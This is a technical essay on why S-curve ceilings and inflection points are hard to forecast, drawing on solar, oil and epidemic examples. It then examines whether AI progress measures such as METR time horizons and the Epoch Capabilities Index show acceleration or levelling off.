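An S-curve bends because something reduces its growth rate as the level rises. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (*Sigmoids behaving badly*, 2021) write this as y' = rH(y)y. The damping term H is the fraction of the initial growth rate r that remains at level y, and it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, H is 1 − y/K, so at 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value. To infer the ceiling at that stage, a forecaster has to measure that 1% drop.

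Suppose two logistic curves both start at 1 with r = 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other has a ceiling of 1,000. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 10.9. An error of up to 10% in each measurement could easily hide that difference, even though the first curve is already halfway through the time it takes to reach its inflection point.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate r from the same data, which makes the task harder. The last column of the table shows a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and a slightly lower r, chosen so that it matches the first curve at 4.8 years.

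| Year | Ceiling 100, r = 0.5 | Ceiling 1,000, r = 0.5 | Ceiling 1,000, r = 0.482 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 4.8 | 10 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 9.2 | 50 | 90 | 77 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 957 | 939 |

For the first 4.8 years, the first and last curves stay within about 2.3% of each other. Lowering r by less than 4% is enough to hide a tenfold difference in the ceiling. The inflection point varies less than the ceiling, coming at 9.2 years on the first curve and 14.3 on the last.

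Modis (1992), in *Prediction*, reports the same trade-off in simulated fits, where lower estimated growth rates go with higher estimated ceilings. In simulations of this kind, errors in the two estimates can produce the correlation on their own, so it is not evidence for Modis's inference that faster growth leads to a lower ceiling.

With enough data, independent errors average out and a forecaster could tell the curves apart, but only if the curve really is logistic. Suppose instead that H stays at exactly 1 until the level reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Growth is then exponential until the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues point out that even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point would be compatible with any higher ceiling.

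A curve's path up to its inflection point doesn't determine its ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical until they inflect at a level of 0.5. Their damping differs after that, so their ceilings range from 0.67 to 1.

Damping can be invisible at first when its cause lies in a part of the population that growth has not yet reached. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of a new technology whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If they behave differently from everyone else, their purchases don't show when the wider market will fill up. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which early cases were similarly uninformative. In each, 10% of people belonged to one group and 90% to another, but the groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations. A quarter of the population could catch the disease in the first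 simulation, and 99% could in the second. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

The type of measurement error also affects whether an inflection point can be seen in advance. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, up to its inflection point, beside the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x). On an ordinary chart the two lines nearly coincide and are never more than 0.02 apart, but four time units before the inflection point, the exponential is 80% higher than the logistic. A logarithmic chart would separate these curves easily if errors are a fixed percentage of the level, but if errors have a fixed size, as with a coarse instrument, the early points are useless for telling the curves apart.

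### How much of the curve is enough?

Modis and Alain Debecker tried to answer this by simulation. They generated points along logistic curves, added random errors, and checked how well a fit recovered the original curve. Modis (1994) reports about 35,000 fits in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

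Modis's accounts of this result differ. In the 1992 book, Modis mentions over 40,000 fits and says the rule holds "nine times out of ten", which agrees with the 90%. In 2007, Modis again wrote of 40,000 fits but gave the confidence level as 95%, which would mean one miss in every twenty forecasts instead of one in every ten. The 90% figure is safer to use because it appears in the study's own summary.

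Even at 90%, the result is only limited help in seeing an inflection point in advance. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so a forecaster with data for half the curve has already reached the inflection point. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't include the risk that the real curve has another shape. Modis worries less about that risk, because he regards logistic growth in competition as a natural law and blames most failed forecasts on how people apply the law.

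Modis warns that fits are biased towards a low ceiling. Whatever software the forecaster uses, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the data allow, and larger errors make this worse. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is true at either confidence level.

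Research on new-product sales has found the same bias. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines the Bass model, an S-curve in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others imitate them. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of buyers so far, and it rises as more people buy. Across twelve innovations, each 10% increase in adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. In simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, the estimated ceiling could still be 20% too low. Making the model more flexible made the estimates drift more.

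The errors can be far larger when a forecaster has only early data. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 cases and predicted that infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By the time they wrote, the total was already at least ten times as high. They conclude that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

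They also simulated an outbreak and fitted a new logistic curve as each day's cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, around day 20, the fits placed it close to the current day. A logistic curve that is inflecting now has a ceiling of twice the present level, so early estimates of the ceiling tend towards that figure. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating these estimates as lower bounds unless there is reason to think damping is strong from the start.

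A forecaster who knows the growth rate from other evidence should estimate the ceiling better, because errors in the growth rate can no longer offset errors in the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested this 500 times, each time drawing five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the method began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average estimate was already 1 before any data were included.

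### Solar power, birth rates and oil

Forecasters have often expected a trend to flatten long before it did. For years the International Energy Agency projected that annual additions of solar capacity would more or less level off. Wind Works' *Solar Growth Actual Versus Weo* compares these projections with the actual additions, which kept growing exponentially. Annual additions are the first derivative of installed capacity, so each projection placed the inflection point close to the date of the forecast.

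Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar additions to reach no more than 120 to 125 gigawatts (GW) through 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic. In 2025 it installed 605 GW, 12% more than the year before, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

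Solar additions now seem to be falling. The IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first fall in over a decade, according to the Norwegian news report *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). The research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast as recently as August. The main cause is a policy change in China, where solar developers must now compete in auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, compared with 383 GW in 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

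The IEA partly foresaw this. In October 2025 it forecast slightly lower additions from 2026 to 2028 because of slowdowns in China and the United States, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported. The IEA deserves only some credit, because an agency that keeps forecasting a levelling-off will eventually be right. But this time it had a specific reason, which came from knowledge of energy policy rather than from the curve of past installations.

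It is still unclear whether 2025 was the inflection point for installed solar capacity. The IEA expects additions to recover to 632 GW in 2030, just below its figure for 2025, while BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. These forecasts differ by 26 GW, less than the 29 GW between the IEA's own two figures for 2025, 605 GW in April and 634 GW in November. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that additions average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 in the agency's two scenarios. At that pace, capacity would rise in almost a straight line for a decade, with no clear inflection point.

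United Nations projections of birth rates have made the same error for a falling trend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* notes that birth rates in many countries kept falling steadily while the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would soon ease. The decline may recently have ended in South Korea, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. Neither the UN nor the IEA was simply fitting logistic curves, so the statistical bias that Modis describes can't fully explain their errors. The forecasters may also have found it hard to believe that such extreme trends would continue.

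The best-known success is a forecast of American oil production. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that yearly production would follow a bell-shaped curve. The total extracted then follows an S-curve, with its inflection point at peak production. Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970. It peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008.

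Hubbert predicted the date of the peak by combining past production with estimates of how much oil the United States could ever extract. Assuming 150 billion barrels, he put the peak at about 1965, and assuming 200 billion, at about 1970. His curve held for around half a century, until horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it profitable to extract oil from shale. By 2018 the country was producing about 11 million barrels a day, more than at the 1970 peak.

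Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less successful. He expected a peak between 1985 and 2000, but Sandberg and colleagues note that global production kept rising while later forecasters kept predicting that the peak was near. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, but the amount worth extracting depends on prices and technology, and it has kept growing.

### When the limit is known independently

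A forecaster can do much better by measuring the ceiling directly instead of inferring it from the curve. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests extending the current exponential until it hits the known ceiling, then estimating how far the inflection point will lag behind that date, which depends on the damping. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, grows at about 50% a year and has a ceiling of 100. The exponential would reach the ceiling after 9.2 years. The inflection point comes after 9.2 years on a logistic curve, 14.1 years on a Gompertz curve, and 7.8 years if growth is exponential until half the ceiling, as in the earlier example. Here, knowing the ceiling narrows the date to a range of about six years, and knowing the type of damping narrows it further.

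Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of the ceiling. They would trust it only when the ceiling comes from separate evidence, since someone who underestimates the ceiling will conclude too soon that the level has passed a third of it.

In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease provides such evidence. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. Active infections then start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease. This share is 33% if R₀ is 1.5, 50% if it is 2 and 67% if it is 3. The total number of people who have been infected keeps rising after that, to about 80% of the population when R₀ is 2, because people who are already infected still pass the disease on. The formula assumes everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour.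 R₀ is also hardest to measure at the start of an outbreak, when a forecast would be most useful.

Engineering limits can work in the same way. Ho and colleagues' estimate that conventional chips can become about 200 times more efficient comes from the physics of transistors and wires, so it doesn't depend on progress having already slowed. But like Hubbert's estimate of recoverable oil, it covers only one kind of technology, and a successor could raise the limit.

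### A falling growth rate is an earlier signal

A falling growth rate gave up to 27 years' warning of the inflection point in world population, but the warning is often much shorter. To detect the fall, a forecaster can fit a parabola to the logarithms of the measurements and check whether it bends downwards by more than twice the standard error. For each of the three curves with a ceiling of 100, the table gives the first year in which the expected bend is large enough to pass this test, assuming one measurement a year with independent errors.

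| Curve | Inflection point | Fall detectable with 10% errors | Fall detectable with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential to half the ceiling | 7.8 years | Year 10 | Year 9 |
| Logistic | 9.2 years | Year 9 | Year 5 |
| Gompertz | 14.1 years | Year 7 | Year 3 |

With 10% errors, the test gives seven years of warning on the Gompertz curve and almost none on the logistic. On the first curve, the growth rate doesn't fall until the inflection point, so even perfect measurements would give no warning.

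Detection is even harder when growth is slow, because a very gradual fall in the growth rate is then enough to end absolute acceleration. The next table shows how many yearly measurements are needed to detect the slowest fall that would end it.

| Growth rate | Fall that ends absolute acceleration, points per year | Measurements needed, 10% errors | Measurements needed, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
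| 50% | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| 2% | 0.04 | 45 | 18 |

Measuring for longer improves the test far more than measuring more often. Doubling the frequency of measurements over the same period makes the test about 1.4 times as sensitive, while doubling the period at the same frequency makes it almost six times as sensitive.

These figures assume that an error in one year doesn't affect the next. Detection takes longer if growth itself varies randomly and the effects last, as with the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied. Suppose yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of s, and the average drops by D between the first and second halves of the record. Detecting the drop at two standard errors takes about 16s²/D² years. If s is 10 percentage points, a drop of 10 points takes 16 years to detect and a drop of 5 points takes 64.

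A clear fall in the percentage growth rate doesn't prove that an inflection point is coming, because growth may settle into a slower exponential. Sandberg and colleagues also make this point, but they describe the early signal as a negative y''. Before the inflection point, y'' is still positive and only the percentage growth rate has fallen.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem using the first COVID-19 wave in Spain. In their model, a lockdown moves people out of reach of the virus, but some return or never comply. The growth rate of active cases falls to a new constant value, which can be positive or negative. The curve bends downwards either way, so you can't tell from the bend alone whether cases will peak.

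With the middle values of their estimates for Spain, the growth rate would fall by 95%, from about 40% a day to 2.2% a day, and stay there for as long as most people remained uninfected. The doubling time would lengthen from under two days to a month. But this fall would not produce an inflection point, because the growth rate's decline per day would always be smaller than the square of the growth rate.

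Castro and colleagues then fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. Many parameter values fitted the past well, but their forecasts diverged within days, and only 26% of the forecasts led to a peak. The problem persisted with error-free simulated data, and adding more data did not always reduce the uncertainty. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but that doesn't show that the 26% was too low, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March and the conditions behind the forecast no longer held.

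## Does the answer depend on how AI progress is measured?

People, infections and gigawatts are easy to count, and each one adds the same amount to the total. AI ability has no natural unit like this, so researchers have to build a scale. Their choice of scale can determine whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down.

Suppose y is a measure of ability, and someone replaces it with z = f(y), where f is any function that rises with y. Better AI models still get higher numbers, so their ranking stays the same. But differentiating twice gives:

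z'' = f''(y)(y')² + f'(y)y''

The second term has the same sign as y'', because f' is positive. The sign of the first term depends only on how the new scale stretches the old one. If f compresses high scores strongly enough, z'' is negative even though y'' is positive. The logarithm can do this, so proportional acceleration can be negative while absolute acceleration is positive.

Changing the unit or the zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, never changes the sign of the second derivative, because f'' is zero. Any other change of scale can change the sign, and the right choice of scale can turn any curve that keeps rising into a straight line. A claim that progress is accelerating therefore needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress. A claim about percentage growth also needs a true zero. Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot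 as 10°C.

### The same scores on three scales

In this invented example, one new AI model comes out each year, and the models score 50%, 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8% on the same test. The table converts each score into an ability score, and then into the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The conversion from ability to task length comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to real models.

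| Year | Test score | Ability score | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 75% | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 90% | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 96.4% | 3.25 | 28 hours |
| 4 | 98.8% | 3.80 | 210 hours |

All three columns describe the same five models, and each column can be calculated from either of the others. Progress seems to be running out when measured by the test score, which gains 25 points in the first year and only 2.4 in the last. The ability score rises by 0.55 every year, while task length grows by 25 minutes in the first year and by 182 hours in the last.

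The difficulty of the test matters too. On a harder test, where a model with an ability of 3.80 scores 50%, the same models would score about 1%, 4%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Each gain would be larger than the last.

### Why every benchmark produces an S-curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Because the score can't exceed 100%, it must flatten as models improve, even if the ability it measures is accelerating.

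Benchmarks also measure differences in ability poorly at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues note that the first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. How steeply scores rise in between depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most.

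Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the top to be distinguished. A flattening score or a rapid climb on a new benchmark is therefore poor evidence that AI progress is slowing down or speeding up.

### Measuring ability in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no built-in maximum, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

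The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time t, the model's estimated chance of success is:

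p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The exponent β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). With β = 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. If β is the same for every model, the two horizons always differ by the same factor, so they have the same doubling time.

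The time a task takes people is a measure of its difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for four hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

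The professionals are new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the code. If this multiplies every human time by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but their growth rate is still right. An error can distort the growth rate only if it varies with the length of the task.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a plausible systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If so, its times for those tasks are too short, and the time horizon has been growing faster than it seems.

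A time horizon measured in hours has no upper limit, but METR's set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 came close to exhausting those tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is consistent with anything from a marked slowdown to a sharp acceleration. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

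METR extended its tests in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Adding such tasks gives a fuller picture of AI ability, but it also changes the mix of skills being tested, which can change the shape of a trend.

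### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. For the ECI, AI models take the place of people and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

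score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. No single benchmark is useful for comparing both the oldest and the newest models, but when the same models are tested on two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

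The zero point and the unit of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice can't change the sign of a second derivative, but it makes percentage growth in the ECI meaningless.

The logistic curve matters more, because it determines which gains count as equal. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on any one benchmark adds as much to a model's ability as going from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%, which makes the first gain about three times as large as the second. The two versions fitted the data about equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

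Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon are therefore largely the same finding in different units.

The choice of measure affects what people mean by "acceleration". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing for a change of pace, so it tests for proportional acceleration, meaning that the horizon's doubling time gets shorter.

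### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's method assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It let difficulty follow any curve that rises with human time, as long as the curve was the same for every model, and estimated the curve's shape from the models' results.

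Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, each doubling of the time humans need added a roughly constant amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

To check whether the more flexible curve was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their methods did better than the straight-line assumption on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was inconclusive.

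The flat stretch can make steady progress look uneven. A line of models that improves steadily will cross it quickly, because a small gain in ability makes much longer tasks manageable. The time horizon will therefore seem to grow faster as models enter the stretch and slower as they leave it. The first term in the formula for z'' produces this effect.

But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially over the long run. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After a simple rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They matched METR's figures more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected time horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

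Forecasts are more vulnerable to this problem. Tasks that take people weeks or months could include another flat stretch or a steep one, which a method that assumes a straight line would not reveal. A sudden change in the time horizon could then come from the tasks rather than the models.

### Is there a right scale for general capability?

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that no good scale exists for AI capability in general. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50% better. Lewis thinks AI measures, too, can usually show which model is better but not by how much, because scores rise with the ability we care about, but the curve relating them could have almost any shape.

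Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours measured capability directly, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in the horizon may reflect roughly linear growth in ability. But this is also an assumption about how hours relate to ability.

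Lewis also doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other. Both seem to start rising faster in 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, began to appear. But many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning were released at about the same time, and they separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. The ECI formula corrects for this only if every benchmark follows the same logistic shape.

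METR's tasks may have a similar flaw. The shortest take a single step, while longer ones require many steps in a row to go right. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 60% to 90%. A steadily improving model would therefore gain points faster once it reached the longer tasks. Fitting one curve to all the tasks could make this look like acceleration.

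This explanation of the bend is plausible, but Lewis doesn't regard it as proven. Nguyen and Fithian's results can't settle whether it is correct, because their methods also assume that every task separates models equally sharply. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that Lewis says separates models less sharply, and this fits the explanation. But WeirdML also allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on.

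### Units with a meaning of their own

The best reply to Lewis is that many questions about AI progress can be answered without a scale for general capability, using units that are already meaningful, such as hours, dollars and arithmetic operations. For example, it makes sense to say that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks more than twice as long as Opus 4.5 could, even though it would be absurd to call it more than twice as capable. Lewis partly agrees and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress.

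The cost of reaching a fixed score is an especially useful measure because stretching the scale doesn't change which models reach that score or how much they cost to use. Roodman and Bye's finding that this cost falls about 13-fold a year therefore holds even if equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in ability. The rate does depend on which scores they chose, since the cost falls fastest for scores that models have only recently reached.

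Measuring the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability avoids the problem in a similar way, but few comparable models exist. When Ho and colleagues compared models within narrow bands of ability, their estimates of the yearly reduction in computing power ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the pace is changing.

The date when AI reaches a given milestone doesn't depend on the scale either. In the example with five models, the task length passes 40 hours, a working week, after about 3.2 years. That milestone corresponds to an ability score of 3.35 and a test score of 97%, so all three columns give the same date.

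A forecast of that date can still depend heavily on the scale, because forecasters tend to extend past trends in straight lines. In year 2, someone who correctly extends the ability score expects task length to reach 210 hours in year 4. Someone who assumes that task length will keep growing by the same number of hours as in the past year expects that to take another 65 years.

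## Is AI progress already levelling off?

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models. They concluded that the curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. If they were right, the time horizon had stopped accelerating in absolute terms and would soon level off. But within three months, METR had measured time horizons for two new models that were several times the curve's ceiling.

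### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The case for an S-curve also draws on two things that could slow the time horizon's growth, both discussed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper. First, recent gains may have been easy ones. Since 2024, companies have trained models to take long series of actions towards a goal, and this may have given a boost that can't be repeated. Second, the compute used to train the most impressive models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, and it may not be possible to repeat that in the next five years. Kwa and colleagues still thought that training models to take long series of actions was more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it, and that better algorithms would partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

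*Large language models are not improving exponentially* also suggests that time horizons may have grown only because people run the models for longer. Once a model makes few enough errors, running it for longer improves its answers. If so, growth would have to slow when spending does. On a benchmark of logic puzzles, the best model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27 and scored much lower.

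The evidence that AI progress is levelling off is mixed. GPT-5.1 did better than the older o1 and o3 on the same puzzles and cost less than either. In METR's tests, most models' performance stopped improving long before they reached the limit on how much text they could produce, so longer runs alone can't explain the growth up to early 2025. Over 80% of the successful runs also cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge, which left plenty of room to spend more.

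The post also criticizes the exponential curves that Mollick drew through benchmark scores. One of them, for a test that compares AI's work with that of human professionals, would have passed 100% in April 2026. An exponential can't describe such a score for long, but the 100% limit comes from the test and doesn't imply a limit on the underlying ability. The time horizon has no such maximum, so a bend in its curve is more interesting.

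### A logistic curve through 15 models

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. Most of the difference comes from how they measured the error, so it doesn't clearly favour the logistic.

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a given percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the newest models affect the fit far more than the others. For example, a 30% error on GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes is 41 minutes, while a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's two-second horizon is an error of only 18 seconds.

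Refitting both curves to METR's published horizons gives errors close to the reported ones. The four newest models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) account for over 90% of the exponential's squared error. All four were above the curve, so the exponential fitted badly because recent progress had been faster than the long-run trend, which is a poor reason to expect a slowdown. Fitting the exponential the same way as the logistic, by minimising squared error in minutes, reduces its error from 340 to roughly 80.

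The logistic still fits better than that, but it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also calculated the errors on the same models they used to fit the curves, which favours the more flexible curve. They acknowledge both problems and call it unfair to compare curves fitted in different ways.

The bend in the data depends heavily on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon was 173 minutes, only 25% longer than that of GPT-5, released three months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and METR (2026) put its horizon at 289 minutes. The 15 models do not include Opus 4.5, although METR had published that figure in December.

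The refitted curve reaches a little over 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling is about 3.4 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that when the paper came out. This didn't refute the fit, because the 95% interval for the estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But it was a reason for caution, especially since logistic fits to noisy data tend to put the ceiling too low.

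### What METR had reported about S-curves

Ge and colleagues present their result as a reply to METR. They say METR found that logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future, but METR's paper contains no such finding. The version they cite, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, compares exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves in an appendix, and only the exponential fits well. Its only comment on logistic curves is a warning that when a trend shows no signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

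METR has since called the logistic "a poor fit" because growth in the time horizon shows no sign of slowing. This overstates the case, since a logistic with a high enough ceiling fits just as well as an exponential. METR also gives a better reason, which is that early data barely constrain the ceiling.

Even if AI ability did level off, the time horizon might not follow a logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete at least half of all the tasks human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If ability levelled off above that point, the horizon would rise faster and faster as ability approached it. A permanent ceiling of 3.4 hours would require ability to level off much lower, with AI still failing at most tasks that take an expert an afternoon.

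### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second model is more plausible. It splits AI ability into base ability and reasoning, gives each its own S-curve and multiplies the two curves. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. They put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. In this account, gains in base ability were starting to slow when reasoning models arrived and kept overall progress going.

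When the paper appeared, the time horizon was already eight months past its inflection point in the simple logistic, but reasoning was still speeding up in the two-part model. The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then flattens while METR's curve rises ever faster.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the plateau. Growth has to end because the model includes only two S-curves. They also say that multiplying the two parts is an untested assumption, and that the model leaves out other sources of progress, such as better training data. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they don't claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

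### The next models

The table compares METR's later measurements with forecasts from the two refitted curves.

| Model | Released | Logistic | METR's long-run exponential | Measured horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 2.8 hours | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
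| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.2 hours | 3.5 hours | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Some of the gap comes from a change in METR's tests. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The measurements in the table use the new set of tasks, while both forecasts are based on the old set. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

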